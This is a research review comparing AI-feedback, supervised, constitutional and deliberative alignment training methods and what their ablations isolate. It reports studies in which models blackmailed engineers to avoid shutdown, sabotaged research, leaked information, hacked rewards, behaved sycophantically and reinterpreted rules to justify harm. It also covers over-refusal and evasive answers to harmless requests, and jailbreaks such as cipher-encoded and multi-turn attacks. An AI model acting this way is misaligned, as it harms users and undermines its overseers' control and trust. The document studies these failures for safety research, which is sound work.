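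| Strong teacher | GPT-4 | none | about 77–80% | as good as weak teacher with strong critic, or better |
| Strong teacher, strong critic | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | | little or no gain over strong teacher alone |

The approximate figures for Mistral 7B come from differences that Sharma and colleagues report in an appendix. Feedback added 14.4 points to the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and SFT on GPT-4's answers added roughly 20 points. The wording does not make clear the exact starting point for the 20, hence the range. Llama 7B was the exception among the base models, gaining much less from GPT-4's feedback and reaching only 45.0%.

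GPT-4's feedback helped a lot after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers but hardly at all after SFT on GPT-4's own. The benefits of the feedback and the stronger teacher overlap, like those of A and B in the invented example. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains of the feedback stage "virtually entirely" to the weak teacher in their abstract, but only "partially" in their discussion. Which word is right depends on the comparison. GPT-4's labels raise Mistral 7B's score by about 14 points when a developer has only GPT-3.5's answers, but a developer who can get GPT-4's answers doesn't need the labels, at least for this benchmark.

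### Why imitation can keep up

The result is surprising because the critic was also the evaluator, so training on its feedback pushed models directly toward the evaluator's preferences. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation using a bandit problem, a toy task in which a model repeatedly picks one of 100 actions with fixed rewards. The teacher's picks center on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th.

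SFT copies 500,000 of the teacher's picks. Feedback training instead takes 500,000 pairs of the student's picks, labels them according to the true reward, fits a reward model r, and computes the best policy under the usual drift penalty:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( r(a) / β )

Here π₀(a) is the student's original probability of picking action a, and β is 0.1. SFT still ends with the higher average reward. The student almost never tries the best actions, so the pairs contain little information about them. A lower β would let the policy move further from π₀, but the policy could then exploit errors in the learned reward. Feedback could outperform SFT if the student's picks included enough actions above the 80th percentile.

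This explanation doesn't fit the arm in which GPT-4 was both teacher and critic. Every pair in that arm contained an answer from GPT-4, so the data included good answers, but feedback still added little. Presumably GPT-4 preferred its own answer in most pairs, in which case the model could learn little from the labels that it hadn't already learned from SFT on those answers.

A second experiment also suggests that the sampled answers were not the main limit. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two base models that had both been through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers.

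| | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Training Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Training on Mistral's pairs instead of Llama's raised either model's score by 2.6 points, which is small next to standard errors of about 1.7 points. Mistral scored 23.5 points higher than Llama with either dataset. Some of that gap existed before the feedback, but Mistral gained about 12 points even from Llama's pairs, while Llama improved little with Mistral's. How much a model gains from feedback seems to depend heavily on its pretraining.

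### Choices that favored one side

Sharma and colleagues helped the AI feedback arms by using the critic as the evaluator and by including teacher answers in the pairs. Training on these pairs gave better models than training on pairs of student answers.

Sharma and colleagues made other choices that worked against feedback. They tried three learning rates for SFT but used one learning rate and one β for DPO on every model, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later showed how much those settings matter. The DPO runs also lacked fresh samples generated during training. Sharma and colleagues did test PPO, which uses such samples, on Mistral 7B. It gained at most 3.4 points over SFT, compared with 14.4 for DPO, which they suspect was due to their limited computing budget. Their study therefore provides little evidence about well-tuned training on fresh samples.

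The evaluator may also have favored the strong-teacher arm, since GPT-4 was grading models that imitated GPT-4. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage* by training students on answers from different models and then using the same models as judges. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and another judge gives that student 40%, the first judge's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges.

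With Mistral 7B as the student, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. If the same pattern holds for GPT-4, the bias inflated the SFT results more than the feedback results. The bias doesn't appear with every pair of models, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. But repeating the experiment with Claude can't rule it out, because Claude also graded models trained on its own answers.

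Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People can be better critics than teachers, because judging a good answer is often easier than writing one. A contractor who has to write thousands of demonstrations may lack the time or knowledge to write detailed answers but still prefer them. A language model, by contrast, writes detailed answers easily, and comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one because the critic has to read both.

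### Feedback without a stronger critic

Lee and colleagues found that feedback can help even when it comes from a model no stronger than the student, which should not happen if a strong critic merely makes up for a weak teacher. The student was PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. When it was trained with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L, human raters preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model 71% of the time. With labels from another PaLM 2 XS, they did so 68% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The small critic agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one, so even quite noisy labels were useful.

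They also left out the separate reward model and had the critic score fresh answers during training. On helpful dialogue, the critic and the starting model were the same checkpoint, so no stronger model was involved. Raters preferred the trained model 66% of the time, and because the raters were people, preference leakage can't explain the result.

SFT on this critic's answers would have trained the model on its own answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and the model's average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7. Apparently, a model can learn from its own judgments of its answers even when training on the answers themselves doesn't help.

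*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a frozen judge smaller than the model being trained. The two start out about equally good at mathematics, but the trained model soon overtakes its judge. Reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers, then becomes the main concern.

### The same model as teacher or critic

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) nearly repeats Sharma and colleagues' comparison, using a newer model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct either wrote answers for SFT or judged pairs of answers from the 7B model for DPO. Both methods used prompts from the same collection of user conversations. In the plain version, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. In the checklist version, it scored each answer on every requirement in the user's request, and programs checked the requirements they could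 verify.

| | IFEval, average | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| SFT on the 72B model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| DPO, plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| DPO, checklist judge | 78.6 | 84.1 |

InFoBench, like IFEval, tests how well a model follows instructions. Here the strong model made the student worse as a teacher but improved it as a critic when it used a checklist. Judging without the checklist lowered both scores, so the improvement came from the method of judging, including the programs, rather than from AI feedback in general.

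The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, while Sharma and colleagues began with base models, which had not yet been through SFT. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, SFT again supplied most of the gain: SFT on user conversations raised the InFoBench score from 74.8 to 79.5, and checklist training brought it to 80.5.

### Preference pairs without a judge

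Training on comparisons may also teach a model something that imitation can't, whoever supplies the labels. In what Geng and colleagues call delta learning, a model learns from the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a toy test, Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far more than any answer in the data had, and the reverse preference lowered it to 1.1. Pairs with three headings on each side resulted in 6.1, so DPO alone did not cause the increase.

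They then applied the idea to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, no judge | 63.4 |
| The same answers, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data: stronger models' answers, rated by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

This model did not need a strong teacher or a strong critic at the preference stage. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred ones beat SFT on a 72B model's answers. Geng and colleagues caution that SFT may have had little to add because the starting model had already trained on answers from people or GPT-4o.

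*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same pattern. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B hurt the model, while DPO that paired this reasoning with worse examples helped. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first performed worse after DPO on Olmo 3's preference data than at its SFT checkpoint. The model routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and DPO helped only after the team switched off the mechanisms that balance the load across these subnetworks.

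Other work has found limits to training without a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared data from single pairs of models with a dataset that drew on many models and an AI judge. On OLMo 2 1B, the judged data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1.

They argue that style reveals which answer came from the larger model. If the larger model uses some feature with probability p₁ and the smaller one with probability p₂, that feature alone identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

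½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If, for example, the two models box their final answers 90% and 30% of the time, the box alone predicts the right label 80% of the time. DPO can then teach the model to draw boxes instead of solving problems. Adding more models to the pool, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models, so the variety of answers explains at least some of the judged data's advantage. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage on OLMo 2 7B, so the result may depend on the starting model or the prompts.

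A judge may also affect behavior that these benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user to please them, more than doubled during its DPO stage. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the unjudged pairs.

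### Where the question stands

Sharma and colleagues were right that a gain over SFT on a weak teacher's answers overstates what feedback contributes. But SFT on a strong teacher's answers does not always make feedback unnecessary, especially for models that have already had extensive SFT. Whether it does for base models is still an open question. A fair test would have the same strong model write the answers and give the feedback on the same prompts, tune both methods equally, let the feedback method train on fresh samples, and evaluate the results with human raters or an unrelated judge. None of these studies does all of this.

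## Constitutional training: the principles, the documents and the rewritten answers

Constitutional AI, where RLAIF originated, uses a short list of written principles to guide training. The method is named after these principles, but it also has the model rewrite its own answers, and Anthropic's later versions add synthetic documents and stories. Any of these could be responsible for the results.

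### From critique to reinforcement learning

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless.

In the supervised stage, this model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. It then criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and revises the answer. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy and advises against it in the revision. The model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

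In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model compares the two using a randomly drawn principle, and the probability it assigns to each becomes the preference label. These AI labels replace only the human judgments about harm, so the reward model learns from them and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Training then continues as in RLHF.

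### What the original ablations measured

To test whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues had the model revise its answers without critiquing them first. For small models, critiques made the revisions more harmless. For large models they made almost no difference, and many of the 52B model's critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated. The researchers kept the critique step because critiques may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

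The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness either. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. More rounds of revision raised the harmlessness score, but the helpfulness score fell.

In all three tests, a reward model scored the revised answers, so the scores measure the training data, not the models trained on it. Critiques might still affect what a model learns from the revisions even if they don't change the scores.

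To compare the two stages, crowdworkers talked to the trained models and chose between their answers. After the supervised stage alone, the model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than all three, so the second stage added a good deal. The balance may differ in other models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT, though it does not extend this to other model families.

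The constitutional model's lead over the RLHF model trained on human labels is harder to interpret. Anthropic had collected those labels by asking crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that." For the final comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They think the old labels had taught the RLHF model to be evasive, so some of the constitutional model's lead may come from the new instructions and not from replacing people with an AI. The constitutional model also began reinforcement learning after a supervised stage, while the RLHF model began from a pretrained model.

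Training the reward model on the labeling model's probabilities worked much better than training it on those probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the original probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran a cleaner test of the principles. They generated questions about five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and had a 6.4B model write two answers to each. A 175B model labeled the same pairs twice, first using four specific principles for each trait, then using nine wordings of one general principle, to do what is best for humanity. The team trained one reward model on each set of labels, so the two models differed only in the principles used to label their data.

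The specific principles were slightly better at identifying the five traits and closely related ones. The general principle came close on several of them but did poorly on insistence on a self-identity, where its reward model scored the harmless answer higher just under 60% of the time. The general principle did better on ordinary harmful content, which neither set of labels targeted. It also needed a large model, since reward models of 52B parameters or fewer failed to identify most of the traits when trained on the same labels.

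A broader set of questions, still labeled under the general principle, also improved the recognition of ordinary harms. With the specific principles, answers from the 6.4B model produced a better reward model than answers from a 175B model, perhaps because the small model's answers were more varied.

Kundu and colleagues then used three reward models for reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and starting model. The model trained with the general principle and human helpfulness labels was about as helpful as one trained with the 2022 principles and nearly as harmless, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. But its reward model had been trained on questions about such desires, while the reward model for the 2022 principles had been trained on prompts about ordinary harms. The answer pairs also came from models of different sizes, and only the labeling with the 2022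 principles used step-by-step reasoning. Any of these differences could have contributed, so the result does not show that a general principle is better at preventing power-seeking statements.

The third reward model used the general principle without any human helpfulness labels. The model trained on it became evasive after about 250 training steps and grew less helpful as training went on. The method therefore still needed human feedback to produce a model that people would want to use. The supervised stage was apparently unnecessary, since Kundu and colleagues left it out of all three runs. But they started from a model that already had some RLHF training, and they could not measure what the supervised stage would have added because no run included it.

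### Correct behavior and the reasons for it

Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long document, also called a constitution, that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company used the new constitution to correct this.

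Their main measure is how often a model misbehaves, averaged across three honeypots, scenarios that give it the opportunity to do something seriously wrong: blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time. The team fine-tuned it on different datasets and measured the rate again.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
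|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behavior | 30M | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30M | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85M | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3M | about 1% |

For the 15% result, Claude generated scenarios much like the honeypots, and a judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts, about 10,000 in all, reduced the misbehavior by less than a third.

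Next, the team added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed them before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again kept only good behavior, so the assistant's actions were equally correct in both datasets, but with the instructions it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these transcripts brought the rate down to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

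A stronger teacher can't explain the result either, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers it later trained on. But the instructions may have changed more in the answers than the reasoning. They asked for particular values, such as deference to humans, and the answers may also have differed in length or tone. Even the transcripts without added instructions contain some ethical reasoning. In one, the assistant rejects sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity." A stricter test would be to delete the reasons from the better answers, leave the actions as they are and train again.

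In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. Training on 3M tokens of it matched the result of training on 85M tokens of test-like scenarios. It also led to the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The assessment is closer to a held-out evaluation, one that differs from anything used in training or in choosing the method. The honeypots were no longer fully held out, because the team had tried many datasets and kept those that lowered the honeypot rate.

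The advice data are similar in theme to the honeypots, though very different in format. Claude generated the data from the constitution and a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. In many of the dilemmas, the user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by evading oversight.

### The six steps behind the advice data

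Claude produced the advice dataset in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. It invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. It drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. It reviewed the prompt and rewrote it.
5. It wrote an answer, with added instructions in the system prompt to follow the constitution.
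6. It reviewed the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

Kutasov and colleagues report two ablations, each removing one step. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, close to the 22% before any of this training. The other five steps together therefore reduced the rate by only 3 points, and adding the final rewrite reduced it by another 18.

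Steps 5 and 6 both bring the answers closer to the constitution, so step 6 may not account for all 18 points. The reported results cover two of the four ways to combine the steps.

| | With the final rewrite | Without the final rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written with added instructions | about 1% | 19% |
| Answer written without them | not reported | not reported |

Removing the rewrite did considerable damage, so the instructions are no substitute for it in this dataset. Whether the rewrite depends on the instructions is still unknown. If rewriting ordinary answers also led to a rate of 1%, step 5 would be unnecessary. If it led to 10%, part of the gain would come from combining the two.

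The rewrite might work even without a good first answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash with a similar pipeline and found that rewriting even a bad answer can give a better result than a single attempt by the same model. The team's practical advice, which isn't based on a full ablation, is that developers with limited budgets should save their best models for the critique and rewrite.

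Added instructions had also been far more effective in the test-like scenarios, where they helped reduce the rate to 3% without this final rewrite. In the advice data, the rate after adding them was 19%. The advice dataset had about a tenth as many tokens, worded its instructions differently, and resembled the test less. Any of these differences could be the reason, so the value of step 5 for one dataset can't be inferred from its value for the other.

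The final rewrite gives the model a second attempt and also shows it the relevant section of the constitution. To separate these effects, a placebo control would have Claude rewrite every answer without seeing the constitution. If the misalignment rate stayed near 19%, the gain would come from the text of the constitution and not from editing alone.

### Documents, chats and stories

Kutasov and colleagues traced the original failure to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They argue that in agentic tasks the model fell back on expectations about AI it had learned in pretraining, many of them from science fiction. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because a different name may weaken the link to the character shaped by safety training.

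To change these expectations, they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), further training on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents rather than chats. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained the model on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation.

To test the document format, the team turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. In every style the team tried, the models trained on documents recalled more of the constitution and invented less than the models trained on chats. On open-ended questions about values, the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

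A model can recall its constitution without acting on it. Google DeepMind's team found that its early document-trained models could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In its later experiments, training on chats improved results on all four alignment tests, while training on documents improved most of them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall also blackmailed less. But larger document sets could raise recall and reduce blackmail independently, so the correlation does not show that better recall reduces blackmail.

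After training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because it was measured on a less thoroughly trained model and covers blackmail only, so the two reductions can't be compared directly.

The stories contributed part of this gain. Adding about 12,000 of them, or 30M tokens, to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and described what it was thinking. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that these psychological themes matter, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect. Larger document sets, up to 350M tokens, also led to less blackmail. The smaller sets were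 not random samples of the larger ones, so content changed along with size, though the researchers expect this had little effect.

### Does the content of the documents matter?

The baseline in these SDF experiments was trained without the documents, so the gain could come from the constitution's content, from examples of good AI behavior, or simply from training on more text about AI and safety.

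OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) offers some support for the last possibility. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three copies. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on no such documents. They then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

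On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behavior first. In most of the chat tests, the two document-trained copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. The researchers suggest that training on texts about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in those texts behave well. In the agentic tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly, but on blackmail the copy trained on good behavior did better than the one trained on bad behavior. The blackmail result agrees with Anthropic's, but these documents were fictional scenarios and news-like articles and did not teach a constitution.

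A toy experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of the documents matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two different specifications, which are written descriptions of intended behavior. Both specifications included the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical chats about cheese. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Both models had been trained on documents and had the same fine-tuning, so the reasons given in the documents must have caused the difference.

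Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more of them. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules and trained Qwen models on equal amounts of data for each. The first specification contained only the rules, the second explained them, and the third was as long as the second but divided the rules into many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions.

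| Reinterpreting rules to justify harm | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Adding reasons therefore helps more than just lengthening the text, at least with this failure. Adding subrules also helped, so a developer with a terse specification could benefit from either.

### Four starting models and reinforcement learning

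A change in expectations would be of little use if later training erased it, so Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Haiku-class model and tracked them through reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Documents | Chat data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | generic |
| 2 | constitution | generic |
| 3 | constitution | high-quality answers about harmlessness |
| 4 | constitution | questions about the model's values |

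They report that the documents' advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, and that the two worked better together, a positive interaction. Models 1 and 2 had the same chat data, so comparing them supports the claim about the documents.

No model received the better chat data without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether good chats would have made the documents unnecessary. The reinforcement learning also used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents taught. In OpenAI's experiment, which used reasoning tasks instead, most of the difference between good and bad examples disappeared except on the multiple-choice questions.

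Li and colleagues tested documents and fine-tuning separately and together on open models. Together they reduced misbehavior in agentic scenarios from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. The researchers report that neither came close alone. This is clear for Qwen2.5, which still misbehaved in 48% of cases after fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, as in deliberative alignment. For Qwen3, however, the same fine-tuning lowered the rate to 14%, and much more data brought it close to zero without any documents. How much the documents contribute therefore depends on the model and on how much fine-tuning follows.

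The variety of the reinforcement learning environments also made a difference. Kutasov and colleagues took simple environments with harmful requests and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, but left the users' messages unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. Some of the improvement in later Claude models may therefore come from more varied training environments rather than from the constitution.

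### Subtracting a control

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, made a comparison that Anthropic's SDF experiments lacked. They used a pipeline modeled on that of Kutasov and colleagues to generate two collections of about 18,000 advice conversations and stories, each with roughly 45M tokens. One was based on Claude's constitution and the other on an invented handbook about careful work, which covers topics such as thoroughness and mistakes but not ethics, honesty or AI. Claude Opus 5 wrote both collections, so the teacher was equally strong for each.

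They left the weights of a 4B Qwen model as they were and trained small add-ons on each collection. One type, a low-rank adapter, adds a product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. With C for the constitution and K for the control, the combined version is

W + α( B_C A_C − B_K A_K )

where α sets the strength of the intervention. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two collections have in common, such as their style and format, and keep what is specific to the constitution.

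Without subtraction, the constitution add-ons raised the model's rate of resisting multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points. These jailbreaks are conversations that gradually push the model toward a harmful answer. The subtracted versions raised the rate by about 30 percentage points. None of the training data contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. Both versions also almost eliminated a form of agentic misbehavior in which the model leaks embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown.

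The control add-ons instead made the model easier to break with single-turn jailbreaks. Generated advice and stories are therefore not enough to improve safety, even when the same model writes and rewrites them. But the control was not neutral, which makes the 30-point figure harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety training. If that is why the control add-ons did damage, the constitution add-ons probably did the same damage, and subtraction corrects for it. If the damage came from the handbook's lesson, to help carefully with everyday tasks, then subtracting that lesson pushes the model away from helping, and some of the 30 points do not come from the constitution.

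The constitutional collection was also full of ethical dilemmas, while the control dealt with matters such as gardening and travel, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of practice with dilemmas in general. It also can't separate the effects of steps 5 and 6 of Anthropic's pipeline, because both collections went through the added instructions and the final rewrite. Finally, the constitution add-ons trained for the full 16 passes through the data, while the control add-ons stopped early.

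The subtracted add-ons also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, so some of the protection could come from a general tendency to refuse. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the add-ons with a simpler intervention that directly strengthens refusal. It increased unnecessary refusals by a similar amount, but the subtracted add-ons were more than three times as effective against multi-turn jailbreaks.

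## Deliberative alignment: the safety specification, the reasoning and the training stages

In the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, the principles determine the labels, but the model being trained never receives them as input. Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI developed it for o1 and its other o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

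OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company's summary of the paper, describes the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give this model prompts from various safety categories, each with the relevant part of the safety specification. The model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. Have a judge model that also sees the specification score the results, and discard the poor ones.
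4. Remove the specification from the prompts and use the remaining examples for SFT. The model now has to produce the reasoning without the rules in front of it, so it learns what they say.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same judge, again with the specification, supplies the reward.

No human writes or labels the answers. Kutasov and colleagues later did something similar to step 4 when they removed their added instructions before training Claude. In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request in a letter-substitution cipher. The model, o1, decodes it, finds a question about payments the police can't trace, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

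OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Safety training often improves one of these at the expense of the other. But o1 also differed from those models in reasoning ability and in how much computing it used per answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety method. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed against models without this kind of training.

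### The components and how to isolate them

| Component | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Text of the specification | Same pipeline with a different text |
| Reasoning in the training examples | Same prompts and answers, with the reasoning deleted |
| Reasoning at run time | Same trained model, with the reasoning switched off |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | Four runs, with safety data in neither stage, one of them, or both |
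| Filtering | Same number of examples, drawn at random before filtering |

Reasoning appears twice because it could help in two ways. Writing out its reasoning may lead the model to a better decision about the current request. Training on reasoning may also change the model's weights so that it makes better decisions even before writing any reasoning.

### Safety data in each training stage

Guan and colleagues ran ablations on the two training stages. In their introduction, reprinted in the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3*, they report that SFT on the reasoning provides "a strong prior", meaning a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning refines that reasoning.

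*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tests a related method, which trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, to check its first answer against a safety policy and revise it. The researchers ran all four combinations of the two stages and measured the share of safe responses, averaged over three jailbreak attacks.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
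|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 43.9% | 81.6% |
| With SFT | 90.2% | close to 100% |

SFT alone added 46.3 points and reinforcement learning alone added 37.7. The two gains can't be added together, because SFT left at most 9.8 points for reinforcement learning to gain before reaching 100%. *Think-Reflect-Revise* calls both stages indispensable. That is true if the target is near-perfect safety, but SFT alone is enough to reach 90%.

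The stages differed most on one of the attacks, where reinforcement learning alone reached 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5% and the combination 97.0%. Reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that the model already shows sometimes. If the untrained model almost never resisted this attack, reinforcement learning would have had little to reward until SFT supplied examples.

### The specification in the prompt or in the weights

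If a model can follow rules it has just read, a developer might be able to skip this training and put the specification in every prompt. Guan and colleagues also tested that approach. It was clearly less effective than full deliberative alignment, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise Analysis*, a commentary by a company that sells custom AI systems. But the fully trained model had also been through SFT on filtered examples and reinforcement learning with the judge, so the comparison shows only that a prompt can't replace the whole method, not that rules work better in the weights than in the prompt.

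A later experiment kept more of the training constant, and its results favored supplying the policy in the prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains models to look up the relevant policy when they need it. For an ablation, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove the lookups from the training examples, so that the model wrote "According to my safety guidelines" and continued instead of retrieving a policy. Both versions then went through imitation training and reinforcement learning. The models without lookups did not reach as good an overall balance between safety and usefulness. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the lookup, because the rewritten dataset used a different sample of prompts and the reward no longer included penalties related to retrieval.

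The kind of text also matters. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compares extensive safety codes with simple codes plus illustrative cases. Referring to the extensive codes made models less helpful and did not reliably make them less harmful, while training on the cases gave more robust results. Li and colleagues had found something similar when they trained models on documents about principles. Explanations did more than extra subrules to stop the models from reinterpreting the rules.

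Reasoning seems to help when a model has to apply rules written for a particular situation. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), the model receives the rules in its prompt, reasons about the behavioral rules and the safety rules in separate steps, and then revises its answer as a whole. Removing any of the three steps lowered the scores, which measure how well an answer satisfies a detailed specification, and removing all three lowered them most. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker for the narrower task of deciding whether to refuse a request.

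### Does the reasoning change the decision to refuse?

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which look suspicious. Four classifier models classified each final answer as a refusal or not.

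They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, just before the reasoning began.

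An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. If a request is plainly harmful, the internal state may already reflect that, and careful reasoning would reach the same verdict. So Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model answer eight times from each. With q as the share of refusals among the eight answers, they calculated

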